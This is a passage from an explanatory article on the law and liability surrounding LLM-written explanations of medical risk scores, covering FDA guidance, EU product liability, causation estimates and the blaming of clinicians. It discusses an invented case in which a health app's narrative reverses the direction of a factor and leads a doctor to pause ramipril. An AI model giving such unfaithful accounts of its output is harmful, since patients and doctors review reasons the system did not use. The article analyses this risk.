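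The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its final guidance on these conditions in September 2022 and revised it in January 2026. To allow independent review, it recommends that developers describe the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language. It also recommends that they point out missing or unusual inputs for the patient. The 2022 version treated a risk score for a specific disease as outside the exemption. The revision is more permissive in some respects, for example towards software that gives a single recommendation, so summaries of the 2022 version are no longer a reliable guide for developers.

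The law requires that the professional be able to independently review the basis of the recommendation, and a fluent narrative that misstates this basis does not make that possible. The narrative could still appear to meet the requirement, because it would name the patient's glucose, BMI and medicines, and a doctor could check each value against the record. But the doctor would be reviewing reasons that the classifier did not use. A developer could defend such a narrative only by arguing that other parts of the display, such as the attribution itself, gave the doctor what they needed.

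A doctor can work out the score from the points on the Finnish questionnaire, but not from the features in a narrative, even a faithful one. The doctor can still judge whether a blood test makes sense, so a recommendation to test is easier to review independently than the score. Developers who want to rely on the exemption therefore have a reason to present their evidence for the recommended action, not just a list of features.

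The exemption covers only software for health professionals. An app that gives patients a personal disease risk can be a medical device however well it explains that risk, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for many low-risk apps. The hospital's app addresses patients, so it would not qualify for the exemption just because a doctor might also read the message.

### Compensation for harm

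Complying with these rules does not determine who must compensate a patient who has a stroke. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, so operators will have another reason to keep good logs.

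The false sentence looks much more like a software defect than like bad advice in a newspaper column, because the health app's software generated it for one patient from that patient's data and failed to carry a minus sign from input to output. An operator might still argue that the sentence is information and not a product. The new directive excludes information as such, and in a 2021 case against the publisher Krone, the Court of Justice ruled that inaccurate advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper's column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction.

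Causation could be harder to prove than the defect, because some people have strokes whether or not they take their medicine. If stopping a drug multiplies the risk of a stroke by $R$, a simple estimate of the share of strokes that stopping caused, among people who stopped, is:

$$\frac{R-1}{R}$$

If pausing ramipril raised this patient's risk by 40%, $R$ is 1.4 and the share is 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. A court deciding whether the pause more likely than not caused the stroke would therefore rule against the patient, even if a complete log proved the sign error. The share passes 50% only when the risk more than doubles. The directive lets courts presume a causal link in some technically complex cases, which might help. Even so, many misleading explanations will cause harm that nobody can prove in any one patient.

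The operator could also blame the doctor for pausing the drug, but under the directive, a company's liability to the injured person stays the same even if someone else contributed to the harm. In the United States, the "learned intermediary" rule gives manufacturers more protection. A company that adequately warns the doctor about a drug or device usually has no separate duty to warn the patient. An operator might claim that a line such as "clinicians should verify all outputs" was an adequate warning.

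Courts and regulators have begun to address related disputes. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the company behind Character.AI, a companion chatbot, after a teenager's death. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes hospital patients' conditions, over the company's claims about the software's accuracy. The company denied wrongdoing. Neither dispute concerned the explanation of a risk score, but the Texas case shows that a regulator can act on exaggerated accuracy claims before a patient is harmed.

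### Contesting decisions and blaming clinicians

Supporters of a right to explanation see it as a way to hold institutions to account. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they do not know the reasons for it. Van den Bulck and colleagues say narratives are often the main resource people have for understanding and contesting a decision. If a narrative is less accurate for one group, as they found with some LLMs, that group also has less chance to object.

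A patient can object at once if the narrative mentions a glucose result from three years ago or a drug they never took, but they have nothing to check it against if it says a factor raised the predicted risk when it actually lowered it. Someone who wants to contest the sentence about ramipril also needs the attribution, so a useful right to explanation would include the numbers behind the text on request.

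Critics worry that an explanation can shift blame to the person who read it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In the invented case, the operator could say that the doctor had the explanation and could have checked it. Daily Baltic's *Patients trust AI health advice but expect doctors to take responsibility* (2026) summarises an opinion column in which the Estonian commentator Kristjan Port asks how much a doctor must be able to explain about a decision to be responsible for it.

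The argument that the doctor could have checked is weakest for the errors LLMs seem most prone to. If the app had written that smoking lowered the patient's risk, any doctor should have noticed. But when a factor changes the predicted risk in an unexpected direction, LLMs often report the direction that sounds right, and medical knowledge won't help a doctor notice that error. Experiments on whether clinicians resist wrong advice have had mixed results even when the clinicians could judge the advice on medical grounds. The doctor could have caught the ramipril error only by comparing the text with the attribution. Checking 30 such messages a day at two minutes each would take a doctor an hour, while software can make the comparison almost instantly.

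The doctor is still responsible for the treatment. A 2-point difference in a diabetes score, whether positive or negative, is a poor reason to pause a blood-pressure drug, and the doctor should have considered the risk of a stroke. That is an ordinary medical mistake, which can be judged separately from the operator's failure to check its text. Under the Commission's draft, a provider cannot make a high-risk system low-risk simply by requiring a person to be involved, which is similar to the critics' position on human review.

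Patients' expectations may also push doctors towards agreeing with the software. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) reports on an experiment in which 135 American adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex offered a second opinion from an AI assistant. When the assistant disagreed, participants saw the recommendation as less certain and the doctor as lazier, but only if Dr. Alex had seemed human to them. The study measured impressions of the doctor, not whom people would hold responsible for harm.

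In an experiment published in 2025 by researchers at Brown University and elsewhere, mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. A doctor who overrules an app may therefore face more blame if the app turns out to be right. This gave the doctor in the invented case some reason to accept the sentence about ramipril, besides finding it plausible. Hospitals could reduce this pressure by recording why a doctor rejected the software's advice and by treating a reasoned rejection as good practice.
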